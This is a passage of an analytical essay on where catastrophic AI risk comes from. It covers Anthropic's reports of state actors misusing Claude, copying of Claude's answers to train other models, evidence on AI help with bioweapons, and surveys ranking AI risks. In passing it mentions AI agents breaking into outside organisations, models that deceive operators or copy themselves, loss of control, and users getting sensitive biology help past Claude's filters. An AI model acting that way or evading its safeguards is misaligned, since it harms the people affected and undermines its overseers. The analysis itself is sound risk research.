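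Some actors had already reduced their dependence on Claude. The Yemeni group had built offline simulation tools. Mali's surveillance system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not affect it. The Chinese researcher with the Taiwan scenario ran a separate model on an internal network. A record of people who used Claude cannot show how many hostile actors did not use it, because Anthropic would not have seen them.

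Chinese developers may shorten the period of dependence by training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes to Alibaba more than 151 million such exchanges between May and July 2026. It says a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. If so, account bans will gradually become less useful, as one would expect from Toner's argument about falling costs. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has a commercial reason to present the copying as a security threat.

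Some users didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. These included requests from engineers working for a Chinese police bureau and from someone handling data from a Russian defence agency. Such cases show that Claude was useful to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not that the police or the Russian agency had sought it out.

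### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, and it can see little of a propaganda campaign after the material is published elsewhere. Its claims about how much AI helped rest on its investigators' judgement. It often says that a job would once have needed a team, but it had no comparable group working without AI to check this against.

Outsiders corroborate parts of Anthropic's account. Microsoft described the Russian group's attacks through hotel networks in July 2026. A tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI supplied a tip about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts to copy their models, although they share Anthropic's commercial interest in stopping such copying. This evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic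 invented the operations, but it is much weaker evidence of what Claude added to them.

The company also has a commercial interest in what it reports. It concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology skills is through programmes for approved users, which it can run itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the cases. But it admits that its filters failed repeatedly and that Claude helped people it should have refused. It also reported the ten Chinese citizens named for "control", whom it would probably have left out if it had only wanted to advertise its safety.

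Some of the exaggeration came from the press. JNS wrote that the actors had tried to develop "weapons of mass destruction". In *Anthropic report*, an Axios summary, Basu (2026) described a handful of people mounting operations that once took "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". That is close to Anthropic's own claim about labour, but it doesn't account for the operations that failed or never left the planning stage.

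### Bremmer on crises and catastrophes

In a column for GZERO Media, the political scientist Ian Bremmer calls the cases "crisis risks", meaning events that could cause panic and even deaths but would not end civilisation. He puts a misbehaving AI system in the same category as a hostile state using a chatbot. He thinks both call for regulation, and he would like an independent international body to manage AI risk roughly as central banks manage financial risk. He suspects that AI companies talk about extinction partly because it makes their products sound powerful before a share sale.

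Bremmer overstates some of the evidence. He writes that Iran used Claude to attack American ships and that military researchers tried to make bioweapons with it. Anthropic reports targeting advice in the first case and research with more than one possible use in the second. Anthropic's accounts fit his argument better, because the events they describe are even further from a catastrophe.

His view is also reasonable as a description of the harm so far. Hostile states and criminals have done more confirmed damage with AI than developers' own runaway agents have. OpenAI's agents reached little customer content at Hugging Face, while the Russian group took hundreds of gigabytes from governments and companies.

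But as with the attack on Hugging Face, small harms are weak evidence about catastrophes. Bremmer sets extinction aside mostly because the people who warn of it are vague about how it would happen. When pressed, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger, suggested a new virus or a wave of attacks on infrastructure. Bremmer finds this unconvincing, yet he lists bioweapons among the real threats and does not explain why an engineered pandemic would cause a crisis but not extinction. The bird flu in Anthropic's second biology case kills roughly half of the people known to have caught it, and almost nobody is immune, though it does not yet spread efficiently between people.

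## Bioterrorism with AI help

The best argument for worrying about terrorists concerns contagious disease. A bomb or a nerve agent harms only the people it reaches, so killing on the scale of a war usually takes an army. A contagious pathogen keeps spreading after its release, so the number of victims doesn't depend on the size of the group that released it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Black Death killed about half of Europe's population, though nobody had engineered it.

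The number of people who could start a pandemic matters too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises the concern that AI will multiply this number, and Dario Amodei shares it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his fear of giving many malicious but otherwise average people "an easy way to kill millions of people". Suppose, for illustration, that each person able to start a pandemic has a one-in-100,000 chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one of them tries would rise from about 1% a year with 1,000 such people to about 63% with 100,000, even if AI made nobody more violent.

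David Manheim, a researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. The calculation also assumes that people who gain the ability through AI are as likely to attack as trained virologists are. The first group may be more likely to, since virologists have spent years in supervised institutions, but nobody knows the rate for either group.

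Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that defence is slower than attack, because a disease spreads while scientists are developing a treatment. They would let a technology spread freely if it favours defenders, but restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They doubt that spending more on defence would give defenders the advantage, and cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a costly American programme that never produced a reliable shield against nuclear missiles. The comparison underrates public health. If a shield stops nine warheads in ten, the rest can still destroy cities, whereas public health measures can end an outbreak without protecting everybody if they reduce transmission far enough.

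### Aum Shinrikyo's money, staff and failures

Few groups have tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, could name only one, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example.

Aum was far larger and richer than a typical terrorist cell. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, credits it with more than $1 billion in assets and 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide. The cult recruited scientists to develop weapons. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts about 10,000 members in Japan and puts spending on unconventional weapons in the millions of dollars, so most of the cult's wealth probably went elsewhere. The head of the biological work had done doctoral studies in virology, and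 another senior member was a doctor.

The cult seems to have turned to mass murder after it won almost no votes in Japan's 1990 parliamentary election. That year its members sprayed large volumes of what they believed was botulinum toxin from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody became ill. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 they released anthrax from the roof of a cult building in a residential district. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack two years later.

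Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a dangerous strain. He also thinks that even with one, the cult would have failed at a later stage, because its members could not reliably grow or spread the strain they had.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy Secretary who led the project, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum's head biologist knew viruses but had little experience with bacteria. Its chemists did better and made sarin, a nerve agent, which the cult released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where it killed 13 people.

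The cult's own habits also hindered its work. Leaders exaggerated their progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. Rosenau argues that a paranoid group prone to fantasy is badly suited to careful science. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum's record shows that terrorists may want mass death and that biological weapons are hard to make. It is weaker evidence about pandemics, because neither botulinum toxin nor anthrax spreads from person to person. Even a fully successful attack would have harmed only people within reach of the sprayers.

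The one successful attack with a highly dangerous pathogen came from an expert who didn't need a terrorist organisation or an AI model. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the anthrax letters sent to American politicians in 2001 to a US bioweapons researcher who stole the material from his own laboratory.

### Which of Aum's obstacles AI removes

A group like Aum could now ask a language model for much of the knowledge it lacked. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera thinks AI helps a good deal with research and planning but much less with physical work, which takes equipment, materials and practice. If Danzig is right about recipes, a chatbot may help most with chemical weapons, which cannot spread by themselves. The contrast between chemistry and biology is not sharp, though. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable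 knowledge* cites the argument that even using a bread machine takes some hands-on knowledge.

AI might also weaken two obstacles that had little to do with science. A leader whose followers are afraid to tell him that his project is failing can learn it from a model, although Asahara might not have listened. And someone who gets expert guidance from a model needs fewer accomplices, who might talk to the police. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) splits expected harm into the number of attempts, their success rate and their severity. It concludes that AI-assisted planning will probably increase the number of attempts and their success rate, but is less certain about severity.

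Olvera stresses that an attacker has to get every step right. If there are seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. But help from AI also compounds across steps. If AI raised the chance at every step from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would be 0.7⁷, or about 8%, roughly ten times higher. If it gave the same help with only two steps, the overall chance would be about 1.5%. A modest improvement at every step could therefore be more dangerous than a large one in the planning stage.

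An attacker's need to complete every step also complicates the claim that attack has the advantage. Before a release, a defender needs to block only one step, for example by refusing a suspicious order for synthetic DNA. After the release of a contagious disease, defenders have to act wherever it spreads, and the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues is strongest for this period. Governments can still do a lot before a release. The United States issued new rules on synthetic DNA orders in 2026, which biosecurity experts gave tempered praise, according to a digest in Homeland Security Newswire.

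### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps with the physical steps. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The rest had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

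Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. People with AI did better at four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them succeeded at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect, or even reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have improved that chance by more than about 2.6 times.

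If three tasks were independent and AI made people 1.42 times as likely to complete each one, nearly three times as many people would finish all three. The trial's statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for the core sequence, and the interval again included no effect. The seven-step arithmetic may therefore overstate how much AI help compounds, perhaps because the same few capable people tend to succeed at every task.

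The trial cannot settle the question for 2026 models. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12% of people to finish without AI and 27% with it. Most of the models were also older than GPT-5, which OpenAI released during the trial's last few weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

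The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Nobody in it had to set up a laboratory, obtain a dangerous pathogen or hide from the police. But the participants had only eight weeks, whereas Aum kept returning to biological weapons for several years. They were also novices. Somebody with the training of Aum's head biologist could ask a model better questions and notice more of its mistakes, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help a group that already has a scientist.

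How long the result will hold depends on why participants failed. If they mainly lacked manual skill, better models may not change much, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. But Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A better model can remove that obstacle even if the novice is no more skilful.

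The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The mid-2025 result is well below fivefold. The forecast also implies that an attacker would still face other obstacles even after a large gain in laboratory skill.

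### Evidence on newer models

No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared, so most of the newer evidence comes from computer-based tasks, where the gains are much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

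According to Hindustan Times, leading experts averaged 22% on a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices evidently failed to use much of what the models could offer. They may use more of it as they get used to the models, or if they let a model do more of the work.

An AI model's high test scores are a poor guide to how much it helps people in a laboratory. METR (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, but o3 was one of the models available to the novices who mostly failed in the laboratory that summer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

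Experts hired by AI companies to test their models are sometimes more alarmed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, found one chatbot "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The chatbot's maker added safeguards, but Relman considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say such answers reflect public information. Relman's account is good evidence that the safeguards were weak, but it doesn't show how much the chatbot would help a terrorist, because it includes no comparison with someone who didn't have it.

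Anthropic uses separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. In 2025 it could no longer rule out that its models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, and it added safeguards, as did OpenAI and Google. It still ran filters against known weapons in 2026, although some state-backed scientists got sensitive help from Claude despite them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but added that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

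These are a company's judgements about its own products. The qualification "well-resourced" also matters, because it describes a government laboratory or another Aum better than a lone extremist. A model could therefore be dangerous in the hands of a rich and organised group even if Amodei's fear about large numbers of average people is still premature.

### How long dangerous abilities stay with one developer

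A company's filters protect the public only while people have to use the model through that company. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are not far behind the best closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in September 2026 on an index of general ability from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly above the other open models it cited.

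Points on an index do not convert neatly into months, but ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, so this gives a rough idea of how far open models lag. If that lag applied to biology, anybody might be able to download a model about as capable as Mythos 5 by early 2027. It may not apply, because open models are further behind on some tasks than on others, as Kimi K3's results on photographs and drone software showed.

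Some biological tools don't need a frontier model. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes relatively small models trained on genetic data. A team from Stanford and the Arc Institute used two of them to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such tools could help medicine, and they probably help trained biologists more than novices. But a policy that covers only the largest models would miss them.

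Toner wants governments to prepare during the delay before a capability spreads. Britain has begun to do so with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up work on vaccines and keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. SFist reports that the Trump administration, by contrast, has cut some biodefence funding and oversight and left important posts unfilled.

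### Terrorists' dependence on developers

Critics of the rogue-actor framing can reply that AI-assisted bioterrorism is itself a danger from frontier developers, since terrorists depend on models that others build. The critics are largely right about where to act first, because governments can regulate a few companies more easily than they can find everyone who wants to commit mass murder.

But one careful company can only delay the danger. If a competitor publishes a similar model six months later, the danger returns, so part of the risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. Lasting protection would need rules that cover all the leading developers, in China as well as the United States.

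Even if the reply is correct, terrorists are still a source of risk. An AI model that can help somebody start an epidemic does no harm in this way unless somebody wants to start one, and Aum carried out its sarin attacks without AI. Measures aimed at such groups can work even when the authorities know little about their plans. In 1990 Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

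## Attempts to rank the sources of catastrophic AI risk

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, some researchers compare the dangers by breaking each one into parts and judging the parts separately. Others ask experts which danger worries them most.

### Small wars and great-power war

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers, because a clash between nuclear-armed states seems by far the most likely way for a war to become a global catastrophe. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues examined that assumption by looking at every other kind of conflict: civil wars, proxy wars, wars that involve at most one great power, and violence by armed groups. These categories include terrorists and small hostile states.

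Kempkey and colleagues' null hypothesis is that these smaller conflicts matter much less than great-power conflict as a source of catastrophic risk. Their alternative is that the two are within a factor of ten of each other. They suggest that, as AI advances, smaller conflicts could turn out to matter more by making a great-power war more likely, or by increasing the expected harm from terrorism or a loss of control.

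For great-power war, one of their models follows a local conflict as it escalates:

risk of great-power war = rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share of escalations that diplomacy stops)

(The result is labeled a probability, but because it starts from a rate, it is an expected number of great-power wars in a given period.) The last term can matter a great deal. Suppose diplomats stop 98% of escalations, and AI then makes their work harder by speeding up weapons or flooding a crisis with fake evidence. If their success rate falls to 96%, the risk doubles.

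The Cold War offers only a weak objection. Its dozens of proxy wars produced no direct war between the superpowers, but even 50 such wars would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a risk above about 6% per war. Kempkey and colleagues reply to the objection that leaders successfully managed a high risk, sometimes only just. They cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, and the promise failed to prevent escalation in 41% of them. They also cite 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, but they don't show that these were connected to proxy wars.

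Their other model treats smaller conflicts as a multiplier on the ordinary risk of a great-power crisis turning into war, where a value of 1 means they make no difference. The main example of how the value might rise is Ukraine, where both sides have developed AI targeting and more autonomous drones in combat. One Ukrainian system flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share what they learn from the fighting, which puts pressure on other militaries to keep up. An embargoed state can therefore add to a great-power race without planning a catastrophe.

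Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely, partly because cheap drones may favour defenders, which would tend to keep the peace.

For terrorism, they use the formula from the discussion of bioterrorism: expected harm = attempts × success rate × severity. The table shows how likely they think each factor is to rise as AI advances.

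| Route | Attempts | Success rate | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

The evidence is firmest for the spread of skills from war zones, but so far these are human skills. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare, though the rise in attacks came before those reports.

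The verdicts in the table give only the direction of each change. A success rate that is "highly likely" to rise could rise only from 1% to 1.1%, so nobody can use these entries in the formula to calculate a number of deaths.

Kempkey and colleagues consider their argument about loss of control the most speculative, and they don't estimate the risk. An army under pressure might deploy a poorly tested system and give it authority that officials would normally keep. In a war zone, outsiders might not notice the system misbehaving, or might be unable to reach it to shut it down. But commanders might avoid a weapon they cannot predict, since a failure in battle could be disastrous for them.

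They find the null hypothesis "poorly supported" for great-power war and terrorism, and think anyone who dismisses smaller conflicts should now have to justify doing so. But they never estimate the risk from great-power conflict, so they acknowledge that they cannot show whether the risk from smaller conflicts is within a factor of ten of it. All the routes they describe depend on capable AI reaching small states or armed groups, and they don't forecast when that will happen. If AI spreads slowly, the effects will arrive later or be weaker.

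### A worked example with invented inputs

A full ranking would need numbers for every factor. Suppose, for illustration, that terrorists try to start a pandemic twice a year, that each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and that a success kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 2 × 0.001 × 10 million, or 20,000 deaths a year. A loss of control that killed all 8 billion people would have the same expected toll if its probability were 1 in 400,000 a year. Anyone who accepts the figures for terrorism and thinks a loss of control is more likely than that should rank loss of control as the larger danger.

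That break-even figure is 2.5 in a million, slightly below the limit Arthur Compton reportedly set on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. An AI project that took a risk at that limit every year would be about as dangerous as these hypothetical terrorists.

If a successful attack kills a billion people instead, the expected toll rises to 2 million deaths a year. A loss of control then has to be a hundred times likelier to match it, which raises the break-even probability to 1 in 4,000, even though the terrorists are no more numerous or competent than before. If we also count the future generations that extinction would prevent, the break-even probability falls again, perhaps by a very large factor.

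Nobody can measure probabilities this small by waiting. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk of a loss of control is below 1 in 4,000 would take about 12,000 years without such an event, and showing that it is below 1 in 400,000 would take about 1.2 million years. The terrorism figures are not much easier to check. Two attempts a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, would produce one success every 500 years on average, so ten years without a success would provide almost no evidence about whether the true chance per attempt was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

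Better evidence is possible for some inputs, such as the laboratory trials of how much AI helps novices. But a trial that estimated the success rate to within a factor of two would still leave severity uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

### Surveys that divide the risk by cause

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, made an early attempt to find out which causes researchers had in mind. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 people working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to "other".

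Three of the scenarios involved AI systems with the wrong goals. In one, a single superintelligence seizes control. In another, several systems seek influence until people lose theirs. In the third, systems gradually steer society towards whatever is easy to measure. The other two scenarios were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" got 20%. Counted separately, misuse was rated about as likely as each of the other four scenarios, but the median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50%. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the survey divides each danger. If Clarke and colleagues had split misuse into bioweapons, cyberattacks and drones, and kept misaligned AI as one scenario, misaligned AI would probably have ranked well ahead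 of every other scenario.

The respondents also disagreed widely and were unsure of their answers. Each scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Their answers are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the AI incidents and laboratory trials of the past few years.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert estimated the chance that particular risks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They gave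 one estimate assuming no new precautions and another assuming "pragmatic" ones.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks rank second, above misalignment and racing, but the gaps are too small to support the view that misuse is the greatest worry. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12.0% to 21.6% for racing.

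The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and malfunctions, so a model that helped someone make a bioweapon would fit both there and under weapons. The weapons category includes national programmes for autonomous weapons, which could belong to the United States or China, and no row covers only terrorists and small hostile states.

The low threshold for a catastrophe is another problem, because a $100 billion cyberattack counts the same as the death of a billion people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths, gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the difference may come from the choice of experts. Many work on AI risk professionally, some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks in their own field, which are probably the ones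 they worry about most.

The ranking may also depend on how severe the outcome is. A terrorist attack could plausibly kill a million people, but killing everyone, or permanently disempowering them, is much harder. Misuse would therefore probably rank higher in a survey about large disasters than in one about extinction. The two surveys fit that pattern, but they differ in so many other ways that this is only weak evidence.

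Another result deserves little weight, although it fits the pattern closely. In November, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models about extinction or permanent disempowerment. The models named loss of control as the main cause in 88% of their answers, racing in 10%, and malicious use in almost none. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published polls of experts. The format also exaggerates the result, because each model had to choose one cause. If every model had put the probability of loss of control being the cause at 55% and malicious use at 45%, and had named the likelier cause, malicious use would still have scored zero.

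Some experts point to sources of risk other than terrorists and runaway machines. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one respondent writes that the pressing risk is "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thinks people wrongly trace catastrophe to rogue AI when it could come from slow harms such as rising inequality and the loss of a shared view of the facts. These are selected comments, so they don't show how common either opinion is.

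Such surveys are good evidence of what experts believe, and they refute any claim that experts agree terrorists are the main danger, or agree they are a negligible one. But the surveys are poor evidence of the dangers themselves. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that expert opinion on loss of control "cannot replace research". Experts can be badly wrong even about a question that an experiment settles within months, as they were about the laboratory trial of novices, and their estimates of extinction risk will never get a comparable check.

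### Catastrophes with several causes

Giving a percentage for each cause suggests that each catastrophe has only one. Hendrycks and colleagues call their four categories "proximate causes", which allows for earlier causes too. In the earlier example, terrorists start a pandemic with a model that a company, under pressure from a competitor, released too early or failed to secure. The terrorists, the company and the competition would all be causes of that pandemic.

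Suppose this chain of events has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and requires all three of the terrorists' intent, the company's carelessness and the pressure of the race. Removing any one of them would eliminate the whole 1%. By that test, each is responsible for 100% of the risk, and the shares add up to 300%. Assigning each a third would be an accounting rule, and a government couldn't use it to work out how much risk it could remove by acting on any one of them.

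The shares can also add up to less than the whole. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models and terrorists could use either for an attack. If only one company had withheld its model, the terrorists would have used the other's, so by the same test neither company is responsible for any of the risk, even though there would have been no attack if both had withheld their models.

Most of the risk can therefore come from frontier developers and most of it from terrorists, if "come from" means that the harm would not happen without them. The two claims conflict only over catastrophes that involve one group and not the other, such as a loss of control with no malicious user or a terrorist attack using a small biological model from a university laboratory.

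Kempkey and colleagues run into this problem in their argument about great-power war. If a civil war draws in the United States and China and they end up fighting each other, the deaths count as harm from both a smaller conflict and a great-power conflict. Such cases show that smaller conflicts can cause great-power wars, but not that they are a comparable danger apart from the great-power wars they cause.

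Clarke and colleagues also had trouble defining which catastrophes AI causes. A reader pointed out that their definition of an AI catastrophe would include a nuclear war in 2050 that happened because no one had built a well-designed AI that would have prevented it. They replied that they had meant to include such cases, although respondents may not have realised it. In the same discussion, they conceded that the scenarios were not cleanly separate and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

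The experts in the Delphi study answered separate questions about danger and responsibility, which avoids some of this confusion. For nearly all the risks, including malicious use, they gave developers of general-purpose models a high or primary responsibility for dealing with them, and governments and regulators a similar share. An expert can therefore name weapons as the greatest danger and still want most of the effort to go into what frontier developers do.

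### The largest risk and the best use of extra effort

Even a reliable ranking by size would not show where to spend the next dollar. In the invented figures used earlier, terrorism accounts for 20,000 expected deaths a year, and a 1-in-4,000 annual chance of a loss of control accounts for 2 million, a hundred times as many. But if a given sum could reduce either the risk of a loss of control by 0.1% or the danger from terrorism by 20%, it would prevent 2,000 expected deaths if spent on loss of control and 4,000 if spent on terrorism. The answer would reverse if the same sum reduced the risk of a loss of control by even 0.3%, which would prevent 6,000 expected deaths.

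Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks would be easiest to reduce, but their two scenarios seem to offer some evidence. Pragmatic precautions cut the estimate for racing by more than half and the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks by a little over 40%. However, the survey did not define the precautions in detail, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The comparison also covers a whole programme of precautions, whereas a budget decision is about adding one measure to those that already exist.

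The formula for terrorism is more useful for choosing safeguards than for ranking sources of risk. Because it multiplies three factors, halving any one of them halves the expected harm, so a government can look for the one that is cheapest to halve. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA reduce the success rate. Vaccines and protective equipment reduce severity, and they would also help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident. Governments can adopt these measures without agreeing on whether terrorists, careless companies or races between companies are the main source of risk.

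Kempkey and colleagues also recommend looking for measures that reduce several dangers at once. They list five factors that recur across their routes to catastrophe: the quality of information in a crisis, the time leaders have to decide, how threatened the great powers feel, the spread of AI capabilities, and the weakening of international norms. All of their routes depend on the spread of capabilities, which gives some support to nonproliferation. But they don't assess what enforcing nonproliferation would require or how long it could work as capable models become cheaper.

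## What the British and American AI institutes were told to examine

In 2025, Britain and the United States each renamed their government institute for testing advanced AI and gave it new instructions. These changes can be used to test the attention claim, that fear of rogue actors draws effort away from dangers in developers' own systems. If the claim is right, loss of control should have moved down the institutes' lists of dangers while weapons and crime moved up, and the institutes' work should have changed to match.

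### The remits before and after

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives four priorities for early tests. Two concern misuse: how much a model could help criminals and weapon-makers, and how well its safeguards would stand up to them. Another covers harm to society, including biased answers, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions. The last is loss of control, which the government broke down into abilities testers could look for, such as deceiving human operators, copying itself and helping to build more powerful AI.

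Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, but does not mention loss of control. It announces a new team on criminal misuse and rules out work on bias or freedom of speech.

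Loss of control reappeared ten days later in a written statement to Parliament. Kyle (2025) cited a warning from an international panel of scientists that risks might come not only from malicious users but "from the models themselves", and he said the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He also promised to test models "wherever they come from". Loss of control was therefore still part of the institute's remit, although the press release had left it out. This resembles the practice Toner suspects, of using misuse as a "fig leaf", but one press release is weak evidence of it.

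Kyle also told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had "always focused on". This isn't quite right, since the 2023 plan included tests for bias and discrimination.

The change in Washington went further. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the original American institute as a Biden-era office in the Commerce Department, meant to understand the risks inherent in AI and give guidance on reducing them. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

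| Subject | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cybercrime in general | Included | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Only in the statement to Parliament | Not mentioned |
| Whose models | All advanced models | All models, whatever their origin | American and "adversary" models |

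CAISI's remit still covers American developers, but its instructions mention backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems. The best-documented cases of AI agents breaking into outside organisations in 2026 involved American models.

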